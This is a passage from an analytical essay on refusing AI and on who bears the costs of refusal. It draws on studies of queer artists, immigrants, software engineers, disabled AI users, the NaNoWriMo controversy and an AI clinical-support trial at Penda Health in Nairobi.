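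Only one of the 15 artists, a game developer, made a living mainly from art, so refusal cost most of them less than it would cost a full-time illustrator. The game developer never used generative AI either. The researchers invited artists with both positive and negative views, but mostly critics volunteered, so the study can't show how common refusal is among queer artists. It cites a survey of Americans by Haimson and colleagues, in which women and transgender, non-binary and disabled people had more negative attitudes to AI than dominant social groups.

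Seo and Ammari (2026), in *Interdependent Navigation and Pragmatic Disengagement*, studied older Korean immigrants around New York. They recruited people through a Buddhist temple and a senior day-care centre in late 2024 and analysed 22 interviews, nearly all with women. The interviews were mostly about phones, YouTube and online banking, with little about generative AI. They use "pragmatic disengagement" to mean the selective rejection of technologies that people find emotionally taxing or risky. One woman didn't bank online because she knew that if something went wrong, she couldn't sort it out in English. Her fear was reasonable. It had taken another participant three days to get a locked account reopened, with half-hour waits on the phone and security questions she could no longer answer.

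Seo and Ammari describe such decisions as refusal, and say that outsiders mistake them for a lack of skill. The term "refusal" fits some cases better than others. One participant ignored YouTube's recommendations and searched for videos herself, because the most-viewed ones tended to be sensational. She rejected one feature and kept using the service. The woman who avoided online banking also made a deliberate choice, but her case is closer to exclusion, because she might well choose differently if her bank offered good support in Korean.

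Some public libraries now teach people how to refuse AI. Cyrus (2026), a librarian in Bangor, Maine, argued in *Information Technology and Libraries* that libraries should help patrons reject technology as readily as they help them adopt it. Niche Academy's *Refusal as Instruction* reports that she especially enjoys working with groups including homeless people and survivors of partner violence, who can have pressing reasons to keep their data private. *Librarians Are Hosting Viral Avoiding AI Workshops* (Price, 2026) quotes another librarian, Bailey, who shows people step by step how to turn off features on popular platforms and devices. Bailey says this is important when "the design seems to force adoption".

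Cyrus's article is a practitioner's column and doesn't measure how many patrons went on to refuse AI. But the classes draw attention to the time and technical knowledge it takes to refuse AI when companies build it into products and switch it on by default. A free class helps patrons with both.

### Data refusal from below

The framework that Zong and Matias built around people with little power describes each refusal of data collection or use by four facets:

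- Autonomy is how the refusal accounts for individual and collective interests.
- Time is whether it reacts to past harm or tries to prevent future harm.
- Power is how far it makes change possible.
- Cost is whether it can reduce the penalties that refusers face, or share them out differently.

The blind job seeker who hoped to set a standard decided and acted alone, but the aim was collective, since other disabled applicants would benefit if employers went back to reading applications themselves. The refusal was also preventive, because it was meant to stop software from screening out future applicants.

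Job applicants who refuse AI as a protest have little power over employers. An employer usually can't tell that an applicant wrote a cover letter without AI unless the applicant mentions it, and an employer with hundreds of other applications has little reason to respond. The burden falls entirely on the applicant, who does more work than rivals who use AI and probably goes through the same screening software anyway.

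The framework doesn't specify how much power would justify a given loss, but it helps show what could be improved. Blind job seekers in the study already exchanged advice about hiring systems through friends and community networks. If they used these networks to complain together about one employer's software, they would be harder to ignore, and no single applicant would have to be the troublemaker. Zong made this general argument earlier in the magazine XRDS (2020), writing that collective action can replace "individual disempowerment with collective power".

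### Does the privilege objection erase these people?

Zong and Matias warn that research on a few influential people's refusals risks sidelining the goals of vulnerable and marginalised people. The same criticism applies to the privilege objection, because a critic who calls refusal a luxury is thinking of an executive or a professor and overlooks the blind applicant and the immigrant, who have their own reasons to refuse. The critic may treat these people as victims who need help to become users, when some of them have considered AI and decided against it. *Data Refusal in Conversation with List Projects 31* (Zong, 2025), a description of a talk, credits feminist and Indigenous thinkers with the idea that "people with the least power in society" can use refusal to challenge authority.

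This succeeds as an answer to the claim that only comfortable people refuse AI, and the Census Bureau's data support it. It also matters for AI literacy programmes. Ford and Ford point out that these programmes treat all non-users alike, although people who have opted out are unlikely to be moved by an awareness campaign.

But the reply doesn't address the more careful claim that disadvantaged people lose more by refusing. A poor person who refuses and loses a lot by it is evidence for that claim. A well-paid professional who gives up AI also can't cite the blind job seeker as proof that anyone could do the same. Under the Privilege Principle, she still has to say what she is doing for people who can't.

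The reply also goes too far if researchers describe all non-use by marginalised people as refusal, because this gives companies an excuse not to fix their tools. A bank could say that its Korean customers prefer to visit a branch, and never translate its help pages. One way to identify refusal is to ask whether people would still say no if the tool worked properly for them. Many of the artists probably would, since they object to how companies make the models, but the immigrant who avoids online banking might not.

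### Refusing to build something

Software engineers ought to find refusal fairly easy, because they tend to be well paid and have scarce skills. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 115 software practitioners about ethical concerns over work they were asked to do, and interviews with 21 of them. The most common concern was military use, which 17 raised, followed by privacy, advertising and surveillance.

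Some engineers refused by working slowly or only pretending to do the task. One deliberately built a poor system for getting round spam filters. Others asked for a different project, turned down job offers or resigned. One engineer who worked on hospital software told a manager to write him up or fire him because he would not put patients at risk with a rushed update, and management reconsidered. Ultimatums like this were less promising when an engineer objected to the whole business. An engineer at a payday lender thought the founders would let him leave if he told them to shut down or lose him.

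Whether people felt able to refuse often depended on money. One interviewee didn't need the pay cheque because his father had died and left him life insurance money, and another's parents had promised to keep him off the street. People without this kind of support mentioned having families to support and relying on the job to survive. Immigration status also mattered. An interviewee said that Indian workers on H-1B visas, which let foreigners work in the United States for a sponsoring employer, often have to find another job very quickly or leave the country, and so "end up taking whatever is available". Widder told Vice that some engineers couldn't risk losing health insurance that their dependents needed.

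The study shows how money prevents refusal, but not how often, because its participants volunteered. A larger survey suggests that many developers have misgivings. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that more than half of 421 developers had regretted the social impact of a project at the company where they still worked, though some may have had only mild regrets, or had them too late to refuse.

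These findings support the privilege objection's central observation. If experienced engineers need savings or an inheritance before they can say no, refusal must be harder for most other workers. The engineers who stayed had often reached the same moral conclusion as those who left, but lacked the means to act on it. That is a reason to make refusal easier to afford rather than to criticise the people who manage it.

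### Refusing to use AI at work

The engineers in that study refused to build things. Employers can now also tell workers to use AI, and some workers can't easily decline. According to the Pew Research Center (2026), 38% of employed Americans use chatbots for tasks at work, a figure that includes both willing and reluctant users. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* cites research finding that employers increasingly make workers choose between using generative AI and risking their jobs. One artist in that paper expected managers to apply the pressure through deadlines, allowing two days for a week's work because a tool was available.

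Ford and Ford found a possible sign of such pressure. People who work from home are more likely than others to use AI, but those who don't use it are about 10 points more likely to have opted out. Ford and Ford suggest that some of them feel AI is being imposed on their working lives, but this is a guess, since the survey had no question about their reasons. Other employers restrict AI use, and Ford and Ford cite a 2024 study of 100,000 Danish workers in which such restrictions were one of the main barriers to using ChatGPT.

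Women may have more to lose from all this, because they use AI less. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) gives these figures for American adults:

| | Men, April 2025 | Women, April 2025 | Men, November 2025 | Women, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal use | 55% | 43% | 67% | 58% |
| Use at work | 48% | 34% | 61% | 49% |

The gap at work shrank from 14 points to 12 over those months, though it had been 8 points in August. Each poll covered 1,100 to 1,250 people, so small changes may be noise. Eurostat found a smaller gap in the European Union, where 35% of men and 30% of women used generative AI.

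Refusal explains some of the American gap, since women who don't use AI are more likely to have opted out than men who don't use it. How this affects their careers is much less certain. Ford and Ford cite a study of 5,172 customer support agents in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average, with the largest gains among less experienced and lower-skilled workers. If other jobs are similar, a woman who abstains early in her career gives up a larger gain than a senior colleague would. But higher productivity doesn't always bring higher pay, and neither NORC nor Ford and Ford followed people over time to see who got promoted. In a survey Ford and Ford also cite, fewer than one in five workers said AI had made them more productive.

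### What unions and a right to refuse would change

A worker can do little about these costs alone. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a study of ethics in software development, describes relying on individual initiative as unsustainable without institutional support. Yet only one of the people Widder and colleagues interviewed brought up unionising as a way to change a company, and he had tried to organise a union on his own.

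Collective protection matters most to people with the least security, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that refusing a task carries a 20% chance of dismissal, and that losing the job would cost an engineer with savings two months' pay and a colleague on a visa twelve months' pay. The expected cost of refusing is then 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 months' pay for the engineer with savings and 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 for the colleague on a visa. If a union contract or company policy cuts the chance of dismissal to 2%, the expected costs fall to 0.04 and 0.24 months' pay, so the colleague on a visa gains six times as much from the rule.

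A participant in the study by Widder and colleagues worked at a company where nobody had to take part in software projects involving military use. Under a policy like that, employees don't need savings or seniority to say no. Where there is no policy, refusing as a group can help. Another participant thought managers would take a group's ultimatum more seriously than one person's because they might lose "a big chunk of employees". In *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022) catalogued 150 collective actions by technology workers and examined several successful campaigns. These case studies show that such campaigns can work, but not how often, because they were chosen for their success.

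A right to refuse to use AI would be harder to make effective than a right to refuse military projects. An employee who declines a military project can work on a different project as well as anyone, but one who declines to use AI may have to compete with colleagues who finish sooner, and could keep her job but get poor reviews. To protect her, an agreement would also have to cover workloads and deadlines. One of the queer artists wanted the debate to move this way, from whether anyone should use generative AI at all to workers' rights in creative industries.

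Unions could instead negotiate to keep AI out of a workplace entirely. That would remove the competition between colleagues, but the ban would apply to everyone, including a disabled employee who relies on an AI tool. An individual right to refuse avoids this problem but changes less. An engineer who got himself reassigned told Widder and colleagues, "I didn't kill the project, but I also didn't contribute to it."

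Workplace rights also don't help people who are still looking for work. A blind applicant has no contract with the company that screens her out, and can't threaten to withdraw her labour. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* recommends that hiring systems give applicants an accessible way to reach a person, especially when software rejects them. That would do more than any union could to limit what an applicant loses by refusing AI screening.

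## What disabled people gain and lose from AI tools

The access objection assumes that some people get real help from AI and have no good alternative. Disabled people are the usual example. Two studies published in 2026 asked disabled Americans what they use AI for and what goes wrong, and their answers support the assumption much better for some uses than for others.

### What disabled AI users use it for

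Silverman, Whistler and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Quagmire*, surveyed 1,735 American adults between July and October 2025 for the American Foundation for the Blind, a non-profit. Of these, 1,070 reported a disability or health condition and 665 did not. The researchers developed the survey with more than 15 disability organisations, and people could take it online, by phone or in American Sign Language. They defined AI broadly, including Siri and automatic captions as well as chatbots.

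All the participants already used AI at least occasionally, so the survey can't show how many disabled people refuse AI, and it leaves out anyone who tried it and gave up. The participants were also in a good position to benefit, since 72% of the whole sample had a university degree and 84% had a job. The table shows the share who had used AI for each purpose.

| Use of AI | Disabled participants | Nondisabled participants |
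|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 44% | 26% |
| Captions | 43% | 39% |
| Taking notes or writing | 58% | 64% |
| Therapy or mental health support | 9% | 7% |

AI most clearly serves as an access tool when it describes images. Disabled participants used it for this more than nondisabled participants did, especially at work (32% against 13%). They used AI slightly less for writing, but that doesn't mean they need it less, because the same tool can save one person ten minutes and make it possible for another to finish the job. Blind and low-vision users were somewhat more likely than sighted users to call AI extremely helpful for notes and writing (55% against 47%). Still, the figures are weak evidence that help with writing is mainly a disability issue.

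One disabled student used AI to break assignments into small steps, and valued being able to ask it for help without meeting impatience or being made to feel stupid. Another used it to make course materials work with a screen reader, the software that reads a screen aloud to blind people.

AI can also spare people from having to show private papers to someone else. Among blind and low-vision people who used image descriptions, 60% would rather have an AI tool than a human read sensitive information to them, provided the tool didn't save or share the images. Only 16% would choose the AI if it shared the images with a technology company. So this benefit depends on how the developer handles data, and users can demand privacy protections without giving up the tool.

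Among people who used AI at work, 44% said it made their job harder, with no major difference between disabled and nondisabled workers.

### Errors that are hard to notice

One participant asked an AI tool to read the directions on a tube of skin medicine, and it returned "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". Another used AI to read and complete tax forms that did not work with a screen reader, and would have made serious mistakes without checking the information with a human. AI captions showed someone the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony.

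Silverman and colleagues asked users whether a mistake had ever hurt them or made their life harder. For image descriptions, 91 disabled users and 15 nondisabled users described such harm, which works out to roughly 19% of disabled users and 9% of nondisabled users of those tools. For captions, the figures are about 16% and 6%. Disabled users may encounter more errors because they use the tools more often, or they may suffer more from each error because they rely on the tools for things that matter.

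The medicine error was harmless because an ointment obviously isn't meant to be chewed. If the tool had given a plausible but wrong dose, a blind user might never have known. Disabled users of image descriptions were more likely than nondisabled users to rate them "mostly accurate" (56% against 46%), but disabled users of captions were less likely to do so (51% against 59%). Silverman and colleagues infer that disabled people can detect mistakes in captions better than mistakes in descriptions. This is plausible, since a blind person can't compare a description with the picture. It also means that users' reports probably understate the errors in the tools that help them most.

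Disabled people are also subject to automated systems they did not choose. Among job seekers who had taken an automated test or interview, 15% of disabled applicants had problems other than too little time or changes to their devices, compared with 5% of the others. Those percentages represent only 21 and 3 people. One blind applicant closed the screen reader because the test forbade other programs, and hired a friend to click the buttons. Another used ChatGPT to describe the pictures in a test, but the descriptions kept changing, and the applicant didn't get the job. This applicant needed AI mainly because an employer had chosen an inaccessible test. Personally refusing AI would have taken away the workaround without changing the test.

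### Using AI without trusting it

Johnson, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *I Don’t Trust it, but I Use it*, held seven focus groups on Zoom with 20 disabled people to discuss why people keep using something they distrust, which surveys can't show. The study covered only generative AI, which 17 participants used. Half had more than one disability. The researchers recruited through American community organisations and word of mouth, so the study can't show how common any view is.

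A deaf participant whom the study calls Amy used AI to transcribe her classes because her school didn't provide a transcript. She thought she might have had to retake the course without it. Yet she suspected that companies were selling her data and said she trusted no generative AI tool. Fran, who also distrusted AI, called it a means to an end that "creates access in a world that is fundamentally inaccessible". Lex worried about the environment and about how companies train their models, but had started running emails through ChatGPT after a professor shouted at Lex for sounding unprofessional.

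Johnson and colleagues describe this as use out of necessity, though the necessity has different causes. Amy wouldn't have needed AI if her school had captioned its classes, and Lex wouldn't have needed it if the professor had put up with blunt emails. It is harder to see what an institution could have done for Nicole, a blind designer. Producing visual prototypes had been an obstacle for her for years, and she can now do it by describing them in detail.

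Human help can be a poor alternative to AI even when available. Kim, who has chronic fatigue and dyslexia, appreciated human assistance but said it made her "feel more disabled". Ethan, who is deafblind, had to train people to be around him because his equipment made some of them nervous. Anyone who says disabled people could ask a friend instead of a chatbot has to consider these drawbacks.

Of the three non-users, Sophia, who has severe hearing loss, objected to AI's use of energy and water and to the secrecy of the people who control it. Bond feared that AI would misuse personal information. Jasmine, who is Deaf and communicates mainly in American Sign Language, worried about companies stealing people's voices, and also found the tools awkward because they can't interpret signing. She was both refusing AI and excluded by it, so a tool that could interpret signing would remove only one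 of her reasons.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that Sophia could resist AI because she had other means of access, but her quoted remarks don't establish this. She had tried a transcription service, found it unreliable and decided not to pay for it, so she may have gone without transcription. Her refusal, like that of the blind job seekers who avoided AI, is poor evidence that refusing did little harm.

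### The extra work of using AI

Even disabled people who benefit from AI often pay more for that benefit than nondisabled users do. Johnson and colleagues call these costs accessibility taxes, a term from earlier research for what disabled people have to spend, directly or indirectly, because technology is inaccessible.

Cost restricts some disabled people's use of AI tools. Amy had no paid work and kept reaching the limits of the free version of ChatGPT. Morgan, who is blind, avoided a screen-recognition app that charged by usage because she couldn't tell in advance what a question would cost.

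People also give up privacy to use AI tools. Kim told them about her disabilities because she thought they couldn't help her otherwise. Several participants avoided uploading important documents, which protected their information but left them without the tools' help on the ones they might most want to read.

Getting a usable answer takes effort. When Nicole asked which items on a form were selected, the chatbot told her they were the ones with red check marks, and she had to remind it that she was blind. Tonya, who is Black and has diabetes, got health answers that fit her only when she stated her race and disability in the question.

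Somebody then has to check the AI's answer. Thomas, who is blind, asked a sighted person to confirm important things, and Kim asked her doctor the same questions she had asked the AI. How much this reduces the benefit depends on how many tasks need checking. Suppose a blind man waits 30 minutes for a neighbour to read him a letter, while an AI tool takes one minute. If he has to confirm every letter with the neighbour, the tool saves him no time. If he confirms only one in ten, he spends an average of 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 4 minutes per letter instead of 30. AI therefore helps him a lot with menus, parcels and ordinary post, even if he can't rely on it for prescriptions.

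These taxes make AI less valuable than its sellers suggest, but they don't show that disabled people would be better off without it. Most participants knew about the taxes and still preferred to use AI. Better tools and free subscriptions would reduce several of the taxes, whereas a ban would bring back the original barrier.

### The NaNoWriMo dispute

In 2024 National Novel Writing Month (NaNoWriMo), a non-profit with no particular expertise in disability, used disabled people's needs to criticise opponents of AI. It ran an annual challenge to write 50,000 words of a novel in November. According to 404 Media's *NaNoWriMo Says Condemning AI Is ‘Classist and Ableist’*, its 2023 policy allowed participants to use AI to assist them, though having ChatGPT write the whole novel would defeat the purpose.

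At the end of August 2024, NaNoWriMo published a statement that neither supported nor condemned any approach to writing, including AI, but said the "categorical condemnation" of AI had "classist and ableist undertones". File 770 (2024) reproduced a revised version with the organisation's reasons. NaNoWriMo said that some writers can't afford to hire people to give them feedback, and that some need help because of their disabilities, education or command of the language. It also said that publishers are less likely to offer contracts to writers from under-represented minorities, who may then have to pay to publish their own work.

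Disabled writers were among the angriest critics of NaNoWriMo's statement on AI. C. L. Polk, a fantasy author who identifies as disabled "along multiple axes", accused the organization of "basically asserting that disabled people don't have what it takes to create art", as The Week's *A national writers nonprofit is the latest front in the war* reported. In Wired's *NaNoWriMo Organizers Said It Was Classist and Ableist to Condemn AI*, Jenai May, who is neurodivergent and had volunteered for NaNoWriMo for about ten years, said that many writers in her region were poor or disabled. She found it disgusting to suggest that they should use AI to write well.

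Four members of NaNoWriMo's writers' board stepped down publicly, including the novelists Daniel José Older and Cass Morris. Older accused the organisation of turning "language used to fight actual injustices into a shield" for its business interests. ProWritingAid, which sells writing software and had recently added AI features, had become a NaNoWriMo sponsor that year. The writer Roxane Gay, quoted in Literary Hub, told NaNoWriMo to "just say you wanted the money". The sponsorship gave NaNoWriMo a motive, but Wired reported that it wasn't clear what had prompted the statement. Nobody has shown that ProWritingAid asked for it.

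Other sponsors objected. Ellipsus, which makes a writing tool without generative AI, ended its support, mainly because it thought the statement ignored the theft of authors' work. Dabble complained in *Moving Forward* (2024) that NaNoWriMo had used the words "ableism" and "classism" to dismiss disagreement at the expense of disadvantaged people.

NaNoWriMo added a paragraph about "bad actors" in AI and, after further changes, declared itself neutral. It announced its closure in 2025. Publishers Weekly (2025) reported that the organisation mentioned financial challenges, and that its interim director cited a six-year fall in participation and denied that the closure was a tale of scandal. The organisation had also been in trouble over its content moderation, so it would be wrong to blame the closure on the AI statement.

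### Whose need is it?

The episode shows how a reasonable claim about access can turn into a bad accusation. Friedman, who reports on publishing, quotes a former board member, Mignon Fogarty, who saw nothing wrong with letting writers do as they liked but thought people had legitimate reasons for opposing AI that had nothing to do with class or disability. NaNoWriMo could have defended its members' freedom to use AI without accusing objectors of prejudice.

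A convincing access claim identifies a person, a task that the tool makes possible, and how refusal would take the tool away. Amy's case has the first two, and would have the third if her school banned AI transcription and still provided no captions. In its statement, NaNoWriMo mentioned "some brains" and "certain goals" without naming a user or a task. It also accused people of ableism for condemning AI, although a novelist who condemns AI doesn't stop anyone else from using it. Its argument relied on writing help, which disabled people in the survey by Silverman and colleagues used no more than anyone else.

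Condemnation can still do harm. *AI, Binary Thinking, and Disability* comes from a writer whose chronic illness has left them almost housebound and reduced their reading speed to that of a ten-year-old. AI helps them understand doctors' notes and write to insurance companies without losing a day's energy, and it works better than any other adaptive device they have found. They fear that if the illness gets worse, they will have to use AI to communicate and will then be unwelcome among bloggers who reject anything written with it. Enough hostile readers could exclude the writer without any law. NaNoWriMo might have made a good case if it had started from someone in this position.

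Polk's reply also has a weakness, because a disabled writer can be capable of creating art and still want software to find typing errors or organize scattered notes. NaNoWriMo's statement was vague enough to cover both this kind of help and having a machine write the prose. Polk has good grounds for rejecting the suggestion that disabled writers as a group need AI to write well, but that doesn't establish what any particular writer needs.

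People on both sides spoke on disabled people's behalf. In Scribendi's *No More NaNoWriMo* (2024), a newsletter post about her resignation, Morris denied that generative AI helps disabled people to write, based partly on what disabled friends had told her. Her friends were entitled to be furious at NaNoWriMo for using them in its argument, but their accounts couldn't establish that AI helps no disabled writer. Lex, who had trouble writing professional emails, said that ChatGPT helped a lot.

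### Does AI benefit no one?

Puglisi and Boutin-Cooper (2025) make a much broader claim than Morris. Writing as disabled people in *Disability, Technoethics, and Power*, a zine (a self-made booklet), they argue that AI is an individualistic solution which "benefits none of us".

Puglisi and Boutin-Cooper draw on disability justice, a framework from the activist performance group Sins Invalid. Its ten principles include interdependence and solidarity between people with different disabilities. They argue that AI may help one person cope but leaves alone the social pressures that made coping so hard. AI also harms other disabled people through pollution, lost jobs, bias and mistreatment of workers, and someone who considers only her own needs overlooks these harms.

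They examine two uses closely. One is therapy, where they cite research on chatbots that stigmatise conditions such as schizophrenia, and lawsuits over suicides. The other is help with planning and organisation for people with conditions such as ADHD. They grant that this is a "compelling use case", and that many people with ADHD can't get accommodations at school or work. But they say that AI lets users skip learning ways to cope. They support this with a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which they acknowledge was about essays, in which people who wrote with AI did worse over four months on several measures.

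The claim that AI benefits nobody is false if it means that no disabled person is better off for using it. Amy got through her course, and Nicole could do work that had been closed to her. An app told Thomas that his thumb was covering the camera, so he no longer had to keep retaking photographs without knowing what was wrong. Puglisi and Boutin-Cooper themselves raise the problem of competing access needs, where something that helps one disabled person harms another. If AI is an example, it helps somebody.

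The zine's argument about coping is least convincing for image descriptions and captions, which it does not examine. A blind person who has a machine read a label isn't avoiding a skill she could learn with practice. The zine is stronger on therapy. Among participants in the survey by Silverman and colleagues who had tried both AI and human therapy, 43% found AI less helpful, and four reported dangerous responses, such as diet advice to someone with an eating disorder. However, 29% found AI more helpful.

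A more defensible version of the claim is that AI does disabled people more harm than good overall. Neither study can refute this, since both asked mainly current users about their own experience, and those users may not include people put out of work by AI. The zine doesn't establish it either, because Puglisi and Boutin-Cooper list the wider harms but say that examining them in detail is beyond its scope.

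The share of the harm that comes from access uses would also matter. Stimpunks, an organisation of neurodivergent and disabled people, shares many of the zine's objections but uses AI. It argues that one person's text queries do little environmental damage compared with a data centre whose gas turbines pollute a Black neighbourhood in Memphis. It is stricter about images than text, because AI companies took disabled artists' work without consent and now sell a product that competes with them. Its approach is a more precise form of solidarity than refusing all AI, because it restricts the uses that most directly harm other disabled people.

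If the aim is to reduce AI's total harm, people who use it only for convenience could stop first. In the survey by Silverman and colleagues, about two-thirds of employed participants, disabled and nondisabled alike, used AI at work, mostly for writing and research. A nondisabled office worker could give up much of this without losing access to anything. But ordinary customers help pay for the general-purpose models that some access tools use, so if nearly all of them left, prices might rise or the tools might disappear. *AI, Binary Thinking, and Disability* already describes its author's fear of being unable to afford AI one day. Public funding for access tools would address this risk better than asking everybody to keep using chatbots.

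### Who speaks for disabled people?

Disabled people disagree about AI. Polk, Puglisi and Boutin-Cooper oppose it, the housebound author depends on it, and Stimpunks uses it with misgivings. Nondisabled campaigners on either side can easily find a disabled person to quote.

Survey results are also mixed. Disabled Americans were comparatively negative about AI in the survey by Haimson and colleagues, whereas Silverman and colleagues found many disabled users who valued it. The findings are compatible because people can dislike a technology and still need it, as most of the focus groups did. Citing only attitudes would therefore underestimate disabled people's need for AI, and their use of it may reflect that need rather than approval.

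Puglisi and Boutin-Cooper cite the disability movement's slogan "nothing about us without us" and question how much of the research on AI is done by disabled people. Both 2026 studies partly meet this criticism. Disability organisations helped to shape the survey, and the team that ran the focus groups included disabled people and a researcher who refuses to use generative AI. The slogan covers who should take part in a decision, but not what to decide when the participants disagree.

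Disabled people know their own needs best, but errors in image descriptions show that they can't always tell how well a tool meets those needs. Their claims about other disabled people need the same evidence as anyone else's. So it would be wrong to tell Amy that transcription doesn't benefit her, or to tell Polk that disabled novelists need a chatbot. The same reasoning favours leaving the choice to individuals where one person's use does little harm to others, since a general rule for or against AI use would override some people's judgment of their own needs.

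### When users repair what institutions leave broken

Eggert, a web accessibility specialist, distrusts large language models and would never use one to create something. His November 2026 post, *Band-aid accessibility*, is about disabled people who use AI coding tools to build accessible features or whole apps for themselves, often after years of asking companies without success. He finds no fault with anyone who removes barriers this way, a position he calls "an absolute stance".

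He can relate to the argument that AI companies will use such projects to "accessibility-wash" their ethical problems, much as critics accused NaNoWriMo of using disabled writers as a shield. But his "real worry" is whether the approach can last. Separate apps fall behind the mainstream versions, coding tools may become more expensive, and companies may make accessibility a lower priority because they expect disabled users to fix things themselves.

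Eggert says people who want disabled users to rely less on AI should make their own products accessible, listen to feedback and hire blind interface specialists. This fits Simpson's Privilege Principle well, because a developer who can easily do without AI recognises that others can't, and works on the reason they need it.

The fear that AI will let institutions stop removing barriers is reasonable, because a school saves the cost of a captioner if it expects deaf students to bring their own transcription software. But there is little evidence so far that this is happening. Amy turned to AI because her school failed to provide transcription. Her story would support the fear only if the school had withdrawn a service, or refused to start one, because students had AI. Eggert, who reviews dozens of projects a year, says quality has rarely been as low as in 2026. He attributes this to a general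 lack of testing, which would produce bad software whether or not disabled users could repair it.

Comparing institutions over time would provide better evidence. Suppose 80% of lecture videos at two groups of universities had accurate captions, and one group then gave its students an AI captioning tool. If the share later fell to 60% in that group and 75% in the other, the extra fall of 15 percentage points would suggest that the tool had replaced the universities' own captioning. Researchers could also check whether institutions cite AI when they refuse accommodations, spend less on interpreters and captioners, or take longer to fix reported faults. Neither of the 2026 studies was designed to measure any of this.

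A cut in spending would not necessarily leave disabled people worse off. A university might save money by captioning every lecture with AI and paying someone to correct the results, and its deaf students could be better off. Silverman and colleagues similarly recommend that institutions use AI where appropriate, without replacing human experts, to make documents accessible before publishing them, rather than relying on users to do it with their own tools. The institution then does the work and is responsible for the mistakes. Students can complain to a university that captions a lecture badly, but the university can deny responsibility for mistakes made by a student's own app.

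Even if researchers found that institutions were using AI as an excuse, disabled users wouldn't have a duty to give it up. Amy could have refused AI to pressure her school, but she would have risked failing the course, and the school had already shown it could ignore her needs. A school that wants to refuse AI is in a better position because it can hire a captioner first.

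## Clinics, schools and therapy where human help is scarce

Many schools and clinics can't hire the staff they need, because they lack the money or too few people have the training. Refusing AI there could leave people with very little, so the access objection looks strong. Its strength depends on what people would get without AI, which might be nothing, a poor service, or a good human service that somebody could pay for.

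Michigan Public (2026) describes the experience of Njeri, who works at a clinic in Nairobi, Kenya. An AI tool that double-checks her work led her to examine an infant's heart more closely. She heard a whooshing sound that can be a sign of a heart defect, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Without the tool, she said, the child "would have just gone home".

Njeri is a clinical officer, who has less training than a doctor. This child was much better off with Njeri using the tool than with Njeri working alone. The tool would have been useless to a family with no clinic in reach, since one person had to hold the stethoscope and another had to provide the treatment. If a children's doctor had been available, she might well have heard the sound without prompting, in which case AI was the second-best option.

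A clinic deciding whether to switch the tool off should compare it with Njeri alone, because that is what its patients would get the next day. A government or donor planning ten years of spending should also compare it with the doctor. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. They also report that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. For many patients, then, the realistic alternative to AI is poor care rather than no care.

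### AI Consult in Nairobi

The tool Njeri used, AI Consult, runs on OpenAI's model GPT-4o. Penda Health, a chain of 16 clinics serving mainly low- and middle-income parts of Nairobi, built the tool into its patient records. When a clinical officer finishes part of her notes, the model checks that part and shows a green, yellow or red signal. She has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but she decides what to do. The tool doesn't replace anyone, so refusing it wouldn't bring back a human helper.

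*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to officers with and without AI Consult between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 doctors looked for errors in the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which officers had the tool. The table gives the results from March onwards. The two middle columns can be calculated from the others. For example, one diagnostic error avoided per 18.1 patients is a fall of 5.5 percentage points. If that is 16% of the original rate, the original rate was about 35%.

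| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits with an error, without AI | Visits with an error, with AI | Patients seen per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 28% | 19% | 11.3 |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 35% | 31% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 35% | 29% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 57% | 49% | 13.9 |

These are large gains for a cheap tool, but the raters still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with AI. AI Consult would avoid 5 or 6 of the officers' diagnostic errors per 100 visits. If doctors would have made diagnostic errors in 20% of the same visits (an invented figure), replacing the officers with doctors would avoid about 15. The tool can fairly be called a success compared with the officers alone, and a stopgap compared with doctors.

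The raters saw only the notes, and AI Consult pushes officers to write more, so some of the apparent improvement, especially in history-taking, may reflect better records rather than better care. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't answer.

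Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial, which is better evidence. They assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed more than 9,000 of their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the result favoured AI, but the difference could have been due to chance. The likely effect of AI ranges from 13 fewer failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients.

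The trial confirmed that officers with AI wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans, but it found no improvement in how they prescribed antibiotics for fever or diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. Reviewers examined a sample of 1,000 red alerts and judged 4% of the advice behind them to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But officers fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of the sampled cases, and the reviewers thought most of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. The tool might therefore do more good if officers paid more attention to it.

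In the first weeks of the study by Korom and colleagues, treatment errors at Penda fell by only 4%, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The larger reduction came after Penda had fixed faults in the tool and coached its staff. A donor who gave the same software to a rural clinic with no coaching, and perhaps no electronic records, might achieve little. But Agweyu and colleagues think the benefit could be greater at clinics with lower standards than Penda's, because those clinics have more errors to avoid.

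Penda had also improved care without AI. In 2019 and 2020 it added simple decision trees to its records, which reminded officers of the national guidelines for some common conditions. Together with other efforts to raise quality, these raised compliance from 40% to over 90% within a year. Baumer and Silberman ask whether a low-tech approach would work equally well. Here the answer is mixed, because the decision trees were very effective for the conditions they covered, but officers see far more conditions than anyone had written rules for.

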